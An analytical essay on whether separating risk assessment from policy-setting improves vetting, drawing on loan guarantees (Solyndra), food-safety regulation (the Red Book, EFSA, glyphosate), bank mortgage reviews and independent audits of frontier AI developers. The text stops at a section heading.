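# Separating risk assessment from policy-setting: high-risk investments, public programmes and audits of frontier AI

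## Who proposes, who assesses and who decides

Governments, banks and space agencies often have to judge projects that could lose a great deal of money or kill people. Some of them separate the people who estimate the risk from both those who want the project approved and those who decide how much risk is acceptable. Their reasoning is that an estimate deserves more trust when the person making it gains nothing from the answer. AI companies, legislators and researchers are now arguing about outside audits of the most capable AI systems. At present, the company under audit often writes the safety standard, picks the auditor and controls what the auditor sees.

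### One loan, four roles

A company has made a new kind of battery on a pilot line and wants to build a full factory. Nobody has run such a factory before. The company's bank will lend $500 million only if a public lender guarantees the loan, meaning it would repay the bank if the company cannot.

The company is the proposer and wants the guarantee approved. The assessor is a team of engineers and credit analysts, who estimate how likely the company is to default and how much the public would then lose. The lender's board is the decision-maker and approves, changes or refuses the guarantee. The policy-setter is the ministry that founded the lender. It has told the lender to back new technology and has limited the expected loss on any one guarantee to 12% of the loan, which here is $60 million.

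Suppose the team puts the chance of default at 25%. It thinks the lender could recover 40% of the money by selling the plant, so a default would cost $300 million. The expected loss is 0.25 × $300 million = $75 million, or 15% of the loan, and the board has to refuse or ask for better terms. If the team had said 20%, the expected loss would have been exactly $60 million and the guarantee could have gone through. But no one can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 25% chance for a factory that has no precedent. Since that difference decides whether a $500 million loan can be guaranteed on these terms, it matters a good deal who picks the number.

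If the company supplies the estimate, the people making it will know the battery better than anyone, but they will also have every reason to arrive at 20%. They can do so without lying, by resolving each doubt in their own favour.

The problem is harder to spot when the ministry makes the estimate. Suppose the minister has promised ten new factories before an election. She could announce that she will accept an expected loss of 15% on this one, and parliament could debate that. It is easier to let the estimate drift from 25% down to 20%. The political choice then looks like an engineering finding, and nobody debates it. An analyst who dislikes subsidies can do the reverse, writing 35% and in effect imposing a stricter policy than the ministry chose.

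A board that makes its own estimates can decide first and calculate afterwards, and once it has approved a loan it has a reason not to notice bad news. The strangest combination, though, is a proposer who is also the policy-setter. If the company may write the limit, it can write 20%, and a perfectly honest assessor will then report that an expected loss of 15% is acceptable. Every figure in that assessment is right and the public is no safer for it. (A board that also sets policy is common, and seems less worrying so long as it fixes the limit before it sees the case.)

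Real lenders divide the work into more roles. GAO's *DOE Loan Guarantees* (2012), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes how the Department of Energy vetted guarantees for new energy projects. Congress set the goals. Programme staff examined each project using compulsory reports from independent consultants. A credit committee, most of whose members worked outside the programme, then reviewed the deal, as did a board of senior officials, the White House budget office and the Treasury. The Secretary of Energy made the decision. The roles still overlapped, because the programme that examined a project's risks also negotiated the terms with the applicant.

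### The three parts of the arrangement

Risk assessment is separate from policy-setting when the people who estimate the risk do not answer to the people who set the goals and limits. Discussions of this separation usually start with a 1983 US report on risk assessment in federal agencies, and the European Food Safety Authority puts the idea into practice. An independent technical risk team has the skill to produce its own estimate, and the proposer controls neither its budget nor its chain of command. A compulsory opinion is a written judgement that the decision-maker must have from the assessor before acting, whether or not it is binding.

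Each of these can exist without the others. The battery company's own engineers are separate from the policy-setter because they have no tie to the ministry, but they still work for the company. The lender could employ an excellent independent team whose memos the board never reads. A law could require a written risk opinion in every file and let the proposer's staff write it.

Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels, was the Department of Energy's best-known failure. It received a $535 million guarantee in 2009 and filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit fails to turn up waste in federal loan guarantee programs* (2012). The Center for Public Integrity's *White House budget office raised risk on big solar loan guarantee* reports that the budget office made its own estimate and scored the deal as riskier than the department had. The department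 accepted the worse score and set aside a little more money, but the final decision remained its own and the deal went ahead. The Center for Public Integrity also found that the department announced its intention to award the guarantee in March 2009, before it had final copies of the outside consultants' reviews. It formally approved the guarantee six months later, when a refusal would have meant backing out in public.

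### Conflict of interest, error and fraud

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as money or promotion, will unduly influence a professional's judgement about the primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the influence occurs, so saying that someone has one is a judgement about their situation, not their character. When a vetted project fails, critics tend to use the term more broadly, whatever went wrong.

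In the battery case, suppose an engineer is paid only if the loan closes but still reports 25%. She has a conflict of interest but has committed neither error nor fraud. A second engineer has no stake but misreads the pilot data and reports 10%, which is an error. A third is careful and has no stake, but the company gives him forged sales contracts. The company, as proposer, has committed fraud, and the assessor's independence did not prevent it. A second reviewer catches errors, and checks against original records catch some frauds, but only changing who pays or appoints the engineer removes the conflict of interest.

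Solyndra hired the credit rating agency Fitch to assess it, which is a conflict by the definition above. But according to pv magazine's *Solyndra misled government to secure $535m loan guarantee, investigation finds*, the damage came from what Solyndra told Fitch. Fitch asked whether any customers had received price concessions, and Solyndra firmly said no. Fitch later told investigators that it would have downgraded the company had it known of such practices. A rater paid by the government might well have got the same answer, and independence is of limited use to an assessor who cannot see the facts. *OIG*, a Power Magazine news report on the inspector general's findings, says the department also missed chances to catch the inaccuracies, possibly because of political pressure.

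The DOE Office of Inspector General investigated for four years before publishing *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015). Even so, the passage quoted in PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* leaves open whether certain Solyndra officials had been reckless or had set out to deceive. This illustrates why the National Academies want rules about circumstances rather than motives. Outsiders usually cannot establish a motive, and trying to do so is slow and intrusive. If they wait to judge the decision by its results, the harm may already have happened.

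### The same four roles at an AI company

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer proposes to release a model, its own staff do most of the assessment, and its leadership decides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess first a model's capabilities and then the safeguards. The developer also largely sets its own policy, because it judges the model against a safety framework it wrote, which states which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level, although California has begun to pass laws on AI audits. Outside organisations do part of the assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists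 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that OpenAI agreed to let inside in November 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names METR, alongside SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Responsibility stays with the developer, as Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the developer's position a structural conflict of interest, which includes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. In the battery loan example, this would mean one company writing the limit, making most of the estimate and filling every seat on the board.

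### Audits, evaluations and internal reviews

People often call the outside organisations auditors, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denies that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested in its early days. It describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under a nondisclosure agreement, that did not amount to meaningful oversight.

An evaluation measures what something does, while an audit gathers evidence on whether an organisation's claim is true or whether it meets a standard. An engineer who runs the battery company's pilot line for a month and counts the dud cells is evaluating. An accountant who checks the company's production records to see whether 4% of cells are duds, as it states, is auditing. The term "internal review" can cover either kind of work, as long as the company's own staff do it. Brundage and colleagues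 point out that insiders have access but lack the credibility of someone without a stake, while outsiders usually have that credibility but lack access.

Most outside work on AI models has been evaluation. OpenAI describes its external tests as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods, as a supplement to the evaluations it runs under its own safety framework. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It separately lists reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and these reviews are closer to auditing.

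An audit is limited by the standard it applies. GAO compared the handling of 13 energy loan applications with the programme's own manual and found that the programme had departed from its established process at least once on 11 of them. GAO did not judge the quality of the analysis behind each step, so a file with every step completed but weak reasoning throughout would have passed. Programme staff said some departures arose because they were following newer procedures that had not yet been added to the manual. Brundage and colleagues expect the same weakness in AI audits, where a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before a release can pass an audit of that claim. They want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own.

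The scope of a review matters as much. After Solyndra's collapse, the Obama administration commissioned a review of the loan programmes, led by Herb Allison, a former Treasury official. The Los Angeles Times quotes James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, who complained that the consultants had not evaluated the Solyndra loan and asked how the review could be independent if the administration controlled its content. The review said that the administration had not controlled the team's work. Both could be right, because whoever commissions a review can set its scope and then leave the reviewers alone.

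### What better vetting would mean

The claim that separation "improves vetting" is about results, and at least four seem worth measuring: how many bad proposals get through, how many good ones are lost, how long vetting takes, and whether the assessors' reports are honest.

A project can fail even when the decision to approve it was correct. If the battery lender approves many loans that each carry a true 20% chance of default, about one in five will fail, and each approval will still have been correct under the ministry's limit. The vetting therefore has to be judged across the whole portfolio. Of the 30 guarantees that the Department of Energy had closed by September 2011, two had gone to companies that were bankrupt by the time GAO reported, Solyndra and an energy storage firm with a $43 million guarantee. These two guarantees totalled $578 million out of $15.1 billion, or just under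 4%, whereas the programme had provided for average long-run costs of about 12.5%. This doesn't show that the vetting was good, since the loans were young and had years left in which to fail, but Solyndra's failure alone isn't enough to show that it was bad.

Good proposals that were lost are much harder to count than bad approvals. But a lender that refuses everything makes no bad approvals, so counting those alone is worthless. By September 2011 the department had received 460 applications and rejected 241 of them, and applicants had withdrawn another 113. No one knows how many of the rejected or withdrawn projects would have repaid their loans. A researcher could follow the projects that found money elsewhere, but they were probably better than the rest to begin with.

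Figures on delay are easy to misread. Among applications that reached closing, the median time from intake was 660 days and the longest was 1,731. One group had a median of only 422 days, but for that group private lenders had done their own reviews before the department started counting. The figures also include time the department spent waiting for applicants to produce documents.

In an honest report, the assessor states what they believe, including how uncertain they are. If the battery team privately thinks the chance of default is between 15% and 35%, a report that gives only "20%" is dishonest, even if the factory thrives. A lender with enough loans can test its assessors' calibration by checking whether about a fifth of the projects they rated at 20% defaulted. It can also have a second team, with no stake in the result, repeat some of the assessments before anything has failed. Checks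 on assessments for AI model releases will probably have to rely mostly on the second method, since each developer makes few such decisions and the worst outcomes may happen once or never.

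## Where risk assessment ends and policy begins

Even assessors with no stake in the answer must decide what to assume where they lack data. These decisions are the main difficulty in separating risk assessment from policy, because they belong partly to both. A committee of the US National Research Council examined them in a 1983 report widely known as the Red Book.

Congress requested the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) after years of bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other chemicals. An industry body and two members of Congress doubted that the regulators' assessments were objective and proposed giving outside scientists a formal role in judging the risks. The report endorses some of their concerns but rejects moving assessment out of the agencies.

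### Four steps, with gaps in each

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

- Hazard identification asks whether a chemical causes a particular illness at all.
- Dose-response assessment asks how the chance of illness rises with the dose.
- Exposure assessment asks how much of the chemical people breathe, drink or eat.
- Risk characterisation puts the answers together into an estimate of the harm, with its uncertainty.

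Weighing that estimate against costs, feasibility and politics is a separate activity, which the committee called risk management. For the battery loan, the ministry and the lender's board do this.

At every step, assessors meet gaps that the evidence cannot close. For cancer, the National Research Council counted 25 such gaps in hazard identification and another 13 in dose-response assessment. Assessors must decide, for example, whether a benign tumour counts as evidence that a chemical causes cancer, which of two equally good studies should prevail when only one finds an effect, and whether to rely on the most sensitive strain of rat or combine the results from all strains. Often several answers are scientifically respectable, and some make a chemical look more dangerous than others do. The Council's committee called the choice among them "risk assessment policy", or assessment policy for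 short.

A scientist may sincerely see such a choice as a technical judgement, while an official sees it as a decision about how much protection the public should get. The committee thought that facts, experience and personal values all influenced the choice, and that the scientist could not easily separate them.

### One set of rats, two answers

In an invented example, a company wants to sell a new sweetener, and a laboratory feeds it to rats throughout their lives. No tumours develop in 100 rats on an ordinary diet or in 100 rats that eat 10 mg of the sweetener per kilogram of body weight a day. Of 100 rats that eat 100 mg per kilogram a day, 20 develop tumours. People would eat about 0.01 mg per kilogram a day, a thousandth of the lower dose, and the assessor has to estimate the effect on them.

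One toxicologist draws a straight line from no risk at zero dose to a 20% risk at 100 mg. Each milligram adds 0.2 percentage points, so the risk at 0.01 mg is 0.002%, or 2 in 100,000. If 50 million people ate the sweetener all their lives, 1,000 of them would get cancer because of it. The line also predicts two tumours among the 100 rats given 10 mg, but none of them developed tumours. A true risk of 2% would produce no tumours in 100 rats about 13% of the time, so this result is weak evidence against the line.

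Another toxicologist believes that the body repairs small amounts of damage and that the sweetener does no harm below some threshold. Since the laboratory saw no tumours at 10 mg, she puts the threshold there and estimates that the sweetener will cause no cancers in people.

Suppose the agency tolerates a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. Under the straight-line model, the highest acceptable dose is 0.005 mg, and the sweetener fails because people would eat twice that much. Under the threshold model, the agency might divide 10 mg by a safety factor of 100 and allow 0.1 mg, so the sweetener would pass easily. If the straight-line model is right, the laboratory would need about 150,000 rats to have a 95% chance of seeing even one tumour at the human dose. Nobody will run that experiment, so somebody has to choose a model without it, and an agency that would rather overprotect people than underprotect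 them will choose the straight line. That preference is a policy judgement, although the minister receives it as a toxicologist's number.

Real data can produce gaps just as large. The National Research Council cites an earlier study that fitted three models to the same data on rats exposed to a nitrosamine, a type of chemical that can cause cancer. The study used each model to calculate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7, which is 90 times the lowest figure. The choice of method for converting animal doses into human ones could change the estimated risk by a further factor of up to 35.

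### Why the committee left the assessors in place

The National Research Council recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, but it advised against transferring assessment to outside organisations. Its main reason was that the basic problem was a shortage of data, which such a transfer would not fix.

The committee also thought that the two groups had to talk. Assessors need to know which controls an agency is considering before they can estimate exposure under each one, and officials need to hear directly from assessors how uncertain an estimate is. An outside body would follow its own timetable and priorities. The committee had seen this with workplace chemicals, where Congress had deliberately placed the health experts in a research institute outside the safety regulator, partly to protect them from political influence.

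The committee also argued that separation would merely move assessment policy to a different organisation, which would then have to become politically accountable itself. The sweetener example supports this argument. If the choice between the line and the threshold is partly a policy choice, then a separate organisation of assessors will make policy too.

The evidence for this finding was fairly weak. The committee compared four agencies and found no structure that clearly produced better assessments. But the agencies worked under different laws, and the committee admitted that it had relied heavily on its members' experience. The Food and Drug Administration had also paid for the study, on Congress's orders, and stood to lose some of its assessment work if Congress chose separation. The finding is better read as leaving open whether separation helps.

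The committee wanted three procedural changes instead of a reorganisation. Before each important decision, agencies would publish a detailed written assessment showing which conclusions rested on science and which on policy. Standing panels of independent scientists would review the major assessments. All agencies would follow common guidelines that fixed in advance which assumption to use for each gap in the science.

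The guidelines seem the most useful of these. An agency that has committed to a straight-line model for every carcinogen cannot quietly switch to a threshold model for a favoured company's sweetener, because it would have to explain why it was departing from its own rule. The committee also wanted to leave room for unusual evidence, so companies could still argue that their product was an exception.

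### Europe creates a separate assessor

The European Union made the opposite choice after the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, and in 1996 they announced that BSE had probably passed to people. The same ministry was responsible for the safety of beef and for the interests of the farmers who produced it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to give scientific advice on food.

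El Gemayel (2024), in *The Role of Risk Analysis in EU Food Governance*, explains that the law makes EFSA responsible for assessing risks and the European Commission and Parliament responsible for managing them. The Commission and Parliament must take EFSA's opinion into account but may also consider economic, social and political factors. So EFSA can conclude that a sweetener is unlikely to cause cancer at the amounts people eat, and can tell the public so directly. It cannot approve or ban the sweetener, or decide whether the jobs at a factory justify the risk.

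According to El Gemayel, an official review of EU food law in 2018 still found problems with independence and transparency, even though a separate organisation was assessing the risks. The review traced these problems to strong links between assessment and management. The EU amended the law in 2019. Companies' studies now have to appear online, and companies have to tell EFSA about every study they commission, which should make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. At the Commission's request, EFSA can also commission its own studies to verify the evidence.

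EFSA must have outside consultants evaluate it every six years. Ludden, Godfrey and colleagues (2018), in *The 3rd Independent External Evaluation of EFSA 2011-2016*, concluded that it produced high-quality advice that met officials' needs, although they had specific concerns about its peer review of pesticides. They were less confident about the future, because EFSA relies on unpaid outside experts whose employers must be willing to release them.

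### Glyphosate

In 2015 two public bodies disagreed about whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, was likely to cause cancer. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. According to El Gemayel, the disagreement made the EU's 2017 renewal of glyphosate's authorisation controversial and prompted a citizens' initiative to ban the chemical.

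This case challenges the argument for separation because neither body was responsible for deciding whether farmers could use glyphosate. If distance from the policy-setter were enough to produce a clean scientific answer, the two should have at least come close to agreeing.

IARC and EFSA reached different conclusions partly because they were answering different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, which is hazard identification, and doesn't estimate how much of it people take in. EFSA was advising on an authorisation, so it also had to consider exposure. But EFSA's conclusion about cancer was also a statement about hazard, so the different questions can't be the whole explanation, though people often present them that way.

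IARC considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which mix glyphosate with other chemicals, whereas EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because the EU approves active ingredients centrally and leaves approval of finished products to national governments. Both bodies could be right if the mixtures are more harmful than the pure ingredient.

IARC and EFSA also had different rules of evidence. IARC used only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also used unpublished studies that companies had submitted. IARC's rule lets outsiders check the work, but it meant ignoring some large animal experiments. EFSA's rule brought in more data, but in 2015 the public had to trust studies that they could not read. The 2019 amendment addresses this problem for newer studies. Both rules are assessment policy rather than scientific findings, and both were adopted before work on glyphosate began.

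These differences explain much of the split, but the two bodies also gave different weight to some of the same studies. The National Research Council had listed that sort of disagreement in 1983, when it asked whether positive results should outweigh negative ones from comparable studies. Any figure for each cause's share of the dispute would be falsely precise. EFSA has a legal procedure for clarifying or resolving conflicts with other scientific bodies, and its *Trusted science* counts 13 potential cases since 2006. The public can learn from that procedure why two assessments differ, but not which rule of evidence they ought to prefer.

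### Who should choose the assumptions?

*In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?*, by Erik Millstone of the University of Sussex, distinguishes three models of how science and policy fit together. In the technocratic model, scientists establish the facts and policy follows from them. Millstone rejects this because the evidence is usually incomplete and because facts alone cannot determine what a government ought to do. In what he calls the Red Book model, scientists first assess the risk, and policy-makers then add values and practical concerns. He also rejects this model, because assumptions with policy built into them have already shaped the assessment by the time policy-makers receive it. He thinks elected governments should choose those assumptions, and do so openly.

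His alternative, the co-dynamic model, adds a stage before the assessment in which policy-makers publish the assumptions that scientists are to use. The scientists then assess the risk on those terms, and the policy-makers decide what to do about it. In the sweetener example, a minister would announce before any rat studies began that assessors must assume a straight-line relationship between dose and risk unless they have good evidence of a threshold. Parliament could then debate that assumption. AI developers who write their own risk thresholds in effect settle such questions themselves.

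Millstone quotes the manual of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body that sets food standards. The manual asks risk managers to set assessment policy in advance, in consultation with assessors and other interested parties. He reports that all member governments agreed to do so in 2007, but complains that the EU, Britain and the United States have failed to provide explicit guidance. As a result, scientists make choices that, in his view, they have neither the competence nor the legitimacy to make.

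Millstone's name for the second model is a little unfair to the Red Book. In that report, the National Research Council insisted that risk assessment involves policy choices, named them, and wanted assessors and officials to keep talking to each other. Millstone's criticism applies better to people who adopted the report's division between risk assessment and risk management but forgot the policy choices it had identified within assessment. The remaining difference is over who writes the guidelines. The Council's committee wanted an independent board of scientific stature to draft them and the agencies to adopt them, whereas Millstone wants policy-makers to set them.

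Millstone supports his case with a count of how EFSA treated 154 studies of aspartame, an artificial sweetener, in its 2013 review. EFSA treated as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that had not indicated possible harm, and none of the 73 that had. Chance can't plausibly explain so lopsided a pattern, but differences in study quality could, as could bias. Small or badly run experiments produce more false alarms, so a reviewer who applied one strict standard to every study would probably reject more of the alarming ones, though rejecting all 73 is still striking. Other toxicologists could test for bias by grading the methods of all 154 studies without seeing the results.

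In defence of the present system, EFSA points out that its panels adopt opinions collectively and give each member an equal say, so no single expert can unduly influence the result. This helps against one biased member but does little about an assumption that the whole panel shares. A stronger objection to Millstone's proposal is that it would give ministers a lawful way to apply the pressure that separation is meant to prevent. A minister who wants a particular sweetener approved could order assessors to disregard certain kinds of study. Millstone would have to answer that the minister must publish the order beforehand and consult on it, and that an open instruction is better than a hidden one. This answer works well for general rules adopted years before a case arises, but much less well for a new technology, where the first product is already waiting when the government starts writing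 the rules.

### Distant from ministers, close to companies

EFSA is legally separate from the people who make food policy, but critics have focused on its experts' ties to the companies whose products they assess. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment Errors* (2017) claims that 46% of the 211 experts on EFSA's panels had a financial conflict of interest, down from 59% in 2013. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, reviewed every interest the experts had declared.

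The result depends heavily on its definition of a conflict. A conflict was direct if the expert owned shares in a regulated company, or if such a company had paid the expert or their research team within the past five years, for example through a consultancy contract or research grant. It was indirect if the expert held a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from such companies. After a correction, 26.5% of the experts had direct conflicts, 30.3% had indirect ones and 10.9% had both. About 19% of the experts, or some 41 people, therefore counted as conflicted only because of how an organisation they belonged to was funded. For a reader who thinks such funding hardly affects individual scientists, the relevant figure is still 26.5%.

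Corporate Europe Observatory blamed EFSA for recruiting these experts but did not question their integrity. EFSA held that an interest counts only if it bears on the work of the expert's own panel. The campaigners quote its draft policy as defending this test so as to "not hinder the availability of expertise needed to accomplish EFSA's duties". The European Parliament had repeatedly asked for a broader rule requiring a two-year gap after a financial interest in any company whose products EFSA assesses.

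EFSA adopted a new independence policy in June 2017. Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence*, which EFSA commissioned, covers the first five years. The policy excludes anyone employed by the food industry or holding investments in it. For many other interests, an expert must wait two years after the activity ends, or five to become a panel's chair or vice-chair. EFSA still checks research funding and several other ties case by case against the panel's subject, so it kept most of the narrower test. EFSA reports that it revised the policy in June 2024 and adopted new implementing rules in March 2025. If it penalises an expert for omitting a relevant interest, it now also reviews the scientific work that expert contributed to.

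The consultants judged the system robust and found that EFSA's reputation had improved among the people who deal with it. They were less impressed by its checks for undisclosed interests, which compare one document with another, such as a declaration with the expert's CV, and use no outside sources. These checks found six serious omissions in five years. That may mean that the experts are honest, or that the checks miss interests the experts left out of all the documents they wrote.

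The stricter rules also had a price. Economisti Associati found that EFSA had increasing difficulty in recruiting people with the right knowledge, especially in fields where companies pay for most of the research. It turned more often to "hearing experts", who may contribute information but play only a limited part. The consultants warned that the Parliament's broader test would severely reduce the supply of experts. Corporate Europe Observatory replies that excellence and independence don't conflict, since a panel can invite industry scientists to a hearing and then deliberate without them, as IARC does. This is probably right about facts that a company scientist can explain in an afternoon. It is less convincing about the skill of judging a body of evidence, which the panel needs while it deliberates. (At least the companies do not pay the panels for their opinions, as the clients of many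 auditors do.)

### The argument for separation, step by step

People who want assessors in a separate organisation usually reason that policy-setters press assessors for convenient answers, that separation removes this pressure, and that estimates made without it lead to better decisions. Separation is worthwhile only if all three claims are true.

Policy-setters plausibly press assessors, and the National Research Council described two ways their wishes could affect an estimate. An agency might lean towards caution, or away from it, for all chemicals. Or it might choose cautious assumptions for chemicals it wants to restrict and lenient ones for chemicals it wants to leave alone. The second is worse, because outsiders can at least see a consistent lean and correct for it.

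It seems more likely than not that working closely with policy staff exposes assessors to their influence, although nobody has measured how often this happens. The committee looked for such a link and found no clear evidence of one. But an official who pressures a toxicologist rarely records it in writing, and a comparison of four very different agencies could easily have missed a real effect.

The claim that distance removes the pressure is weaker, because distance reduces pressure from one source and assessors may then feel more from others. Economisti Associati found that EFSA's policy did not mention national interests or political pressure, and that some stakeholders saw a growing risk from these as EFSA passed more of its work to organisations in the member states. The 2019 amendment put representatives of all the member states on EFSA's management board, according to El Gemayel, although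 the law was meant to strengthen EFSA's independence.

Ludden and colleagues, however, concluded that the risk of political interference in Europe would be greater without EFSA, because national bodies would produce more fragmented and less independent advice. This judgement is counterfactual but plausible, because a single government would find it much harder to pressure a panel drawn from many countries than its own ministry's staff.

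The claim that cleaner estimates lead to better decisions has the least evidence behind it. Decision-makers also consider things other than the assessment, so improving it may not change the decision. The National Research Council describes how agencies took different actions on formaldehyde even after a panel of scientists produced a widely accepted assessment of it. The agencies may have been right to differ, since they worked under different laws and dealt with different exposures.

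Sometimes the decision-maker disagrees with the independent assessors. The Food and Drug Administration once asked a board of three independent scientists to assess the safety of aspartame. The board took more than a year and concluded that the agency should not approve it. The head of the agency rejected that conclusion and faulted both the board's science and its reading of the law. The separation produced an independent opinion and a long delay, but the agency still made the decision. Whether the separation made that decision better or worse depends on whether the board was right about aspartame.

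Evaluations of EFSA can't establish how many harmful products reached the market or how many safe ones companies abandoned. Ludden and colleagues relied on documents, case studies, 82 interviews and a survey with more than 1,600 responses, which can show that officials and scientists value EFSA's work. They found that EFSA's own performance indicators mostly counted outputs and did not allow a meaningful assessment of its performance.

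A defender of separation might argue that it is worthwhile if people trust the assessments more, even if the numbers stay the same. The National Research Council accepted that even the appearance of political influence could damage an assessment's credibility. There is some evidence on trust, but it is mixed. Economisti Associati credited the 2017 policy with improving EFSA's standing among stakeholders, but the available indicators showed no overall rise in the public's trust in the EU food safety system.

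## Independent risk teams in lending and spaceflight

Banks offer better evidence about independent assessors than food regulators do, because a large bank judges thousands of similar loans under the same rules and knows within two years which borrowers have stopped paying. Economists have used these records to estimate how independent risk teams affect loan outcomes.

### Four tests of independence

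Suppose a space agency plans to launch a crew on Friday, and an engineer who reviews its missions finds a hairline crack in a fuel valve. The programme manager wants to go ahead. The engineer's independence depends on four things.

A risk reviewer's independence depends on who hires and pays her, whom she reports to, what she can see, and whether anyone can punish her for what she finds. If the programme manager hires and pays her, she depends on the person who most wants a launch on Friday. If her memo reaches the head of the agency through the manager, he can change "crack" to "minor wear" before passing it on. If she gets a slide summarising the valve tests instead of the test records, she can judge only what the manager's staff thought worth including. Leaving her off the next mission would be enough to punish her without firing her, and it would also warn her colleagues.

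An assessor can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a university professor whom nobody at the agency can punish may still see only the slide. The tests also cover only whether a finding is honest and well informed, so an engineer who passes all four cannot stop the launch unless a law or the agency's own rules require her agreement.

### A second opinion on risky mortgages

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications that a major European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer in a branch entered the applicant's details. The bank's software turned them into a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. It then classified each application as green, yellow or red. The loan officer could approve green applications alone, but yellow ones, about 11% of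 the total, also needed a risk manager's approval. The bank rejected the few red ones outright.

Loan officers earned more if they made more loans. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and when too many loans went bad, the bank blamed them and not the loan officers. The risk managers all worked in one city, never spoke to borrowers, and usually decided within a day or two from electronic copies of the documents. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, but they had not budgeted for the work and could not have paid for it out of their income. The loan officer had a reason to overlook this, but the risk manager refused the loan.

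It is hard to tell from the overall default rates whether such reviews help, because yellow loans were riskier from the start. Within two years of the loan starting, 2.81% of green loans and 3.18% of yellow ones had defaulted, which Berg defines as the borrower being 90 days behind on payments or unlikely to pay.

Berg dealt with this by using regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. A borrower rated 5 is only slightly more creditworthy than one rated 6. If the bank sends only the 6s to a risk manager, and the default rate suddenly drops between 5 and 6, the review is the most likely reason.

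The bank also moved its cut-off during the study. Until April 2009 risk managers saw only loans for more than the home was worth (the bank would sometimes finance the taxes and broker's fees too). From May 2009 they also had to approve most other large loans to people with poor ratings. For loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value, this meant everyone rated 6 to 8. Default rates on those loans changed as follows:

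| Period | Rating 5 | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 (no review of either) | 9.36% | 14.15% |
| From May 2009 (review of rating 6 only) | 4.36% | 2.54% |

Before the change, people rated 6 defaulted more often than people rated 5, as the ratings predict. Afterwards, the 6s defaulted less often than the 5s. Both rates fell, partly because the economy was recovering. If the 6s' default rate had fallen only in proportion to the 5s', it would have been about 6.6%. The actual rate was roughly 60% below that.

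Berg's formal estimates are close to this rough calculation. He compared all the loans that the new rule affected with those it did not, and found that review cut the odds of default by almost 60%. The comparison at the cut-off gave a reduction of 66%, or 2.8 percentage points from a starting rate of 4.36%. Default rates fell suddenly when the rule changed, and the bank's staff told him that it did not use the same cut-off for anything else, such as pricing.

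Loan officers could adjust an application to keep it away from the risk managers, so Berg repeated the analysis using the details the officers first entered. The estimated reduction shrank only a little, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, but it was much less precise and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Since his other estimates all point the same way, the effect is very probably real, though "more than half" is a less exact figure than it sounds.

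### Different incentives or a second look?

Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the official who used to argue against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. In his account, the devil's advocate knows no more than anyone else but has different incentives, and he rarely has to defeat a candidate because his presence is enough to make the other side behave. The bank's risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed, so some of their effect may have come from loan officers taking more care with applications they knew someone would challenge.

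The benefit of oversight by risk managers outweighed any harm it did here through two possible effects. Psychologists have found that statistical models often predict better than experts, so a risk manager who overrules a rating could make it less accurate. Other experiments suggest that people put in less effort when they feel controlled.

Berg also considered two rival explanations. If risk managers helped because they were more experienced, they should have made the most difference to inexperienced loan officers, but they made about the same difference regardless of the officer's experience. If they helped by resisting favours to existing customers, the effect should have been larger for those customers, but it was not.

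Berg's study can't separate the value of different incentives from the value of a second review, because the bank had no second reviewers whose pay also depended on volume. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) examines an experiment in which a large bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Those officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. A change in pay was enough to change whom the bank lent to, which makes Berg's explanation more believable.

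By the four tests, Berg's risk managers were only moderately independent. They were hired and paid by the same bank as the loan officers. They saw the documents but had to rely on the loan officer for anything the documents did not show. Each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, so exaggerating could damage the officer's reputation. Risk managers could get into trouble for approving bad loans, but they had also implicitly agreed to approve a certain share of applications, which kept them from refusing everything. They did not, however, have to meet the sales target, and for ordinary mortgages that seems to have been enough.

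### When halving defaults is worth the good loans refused

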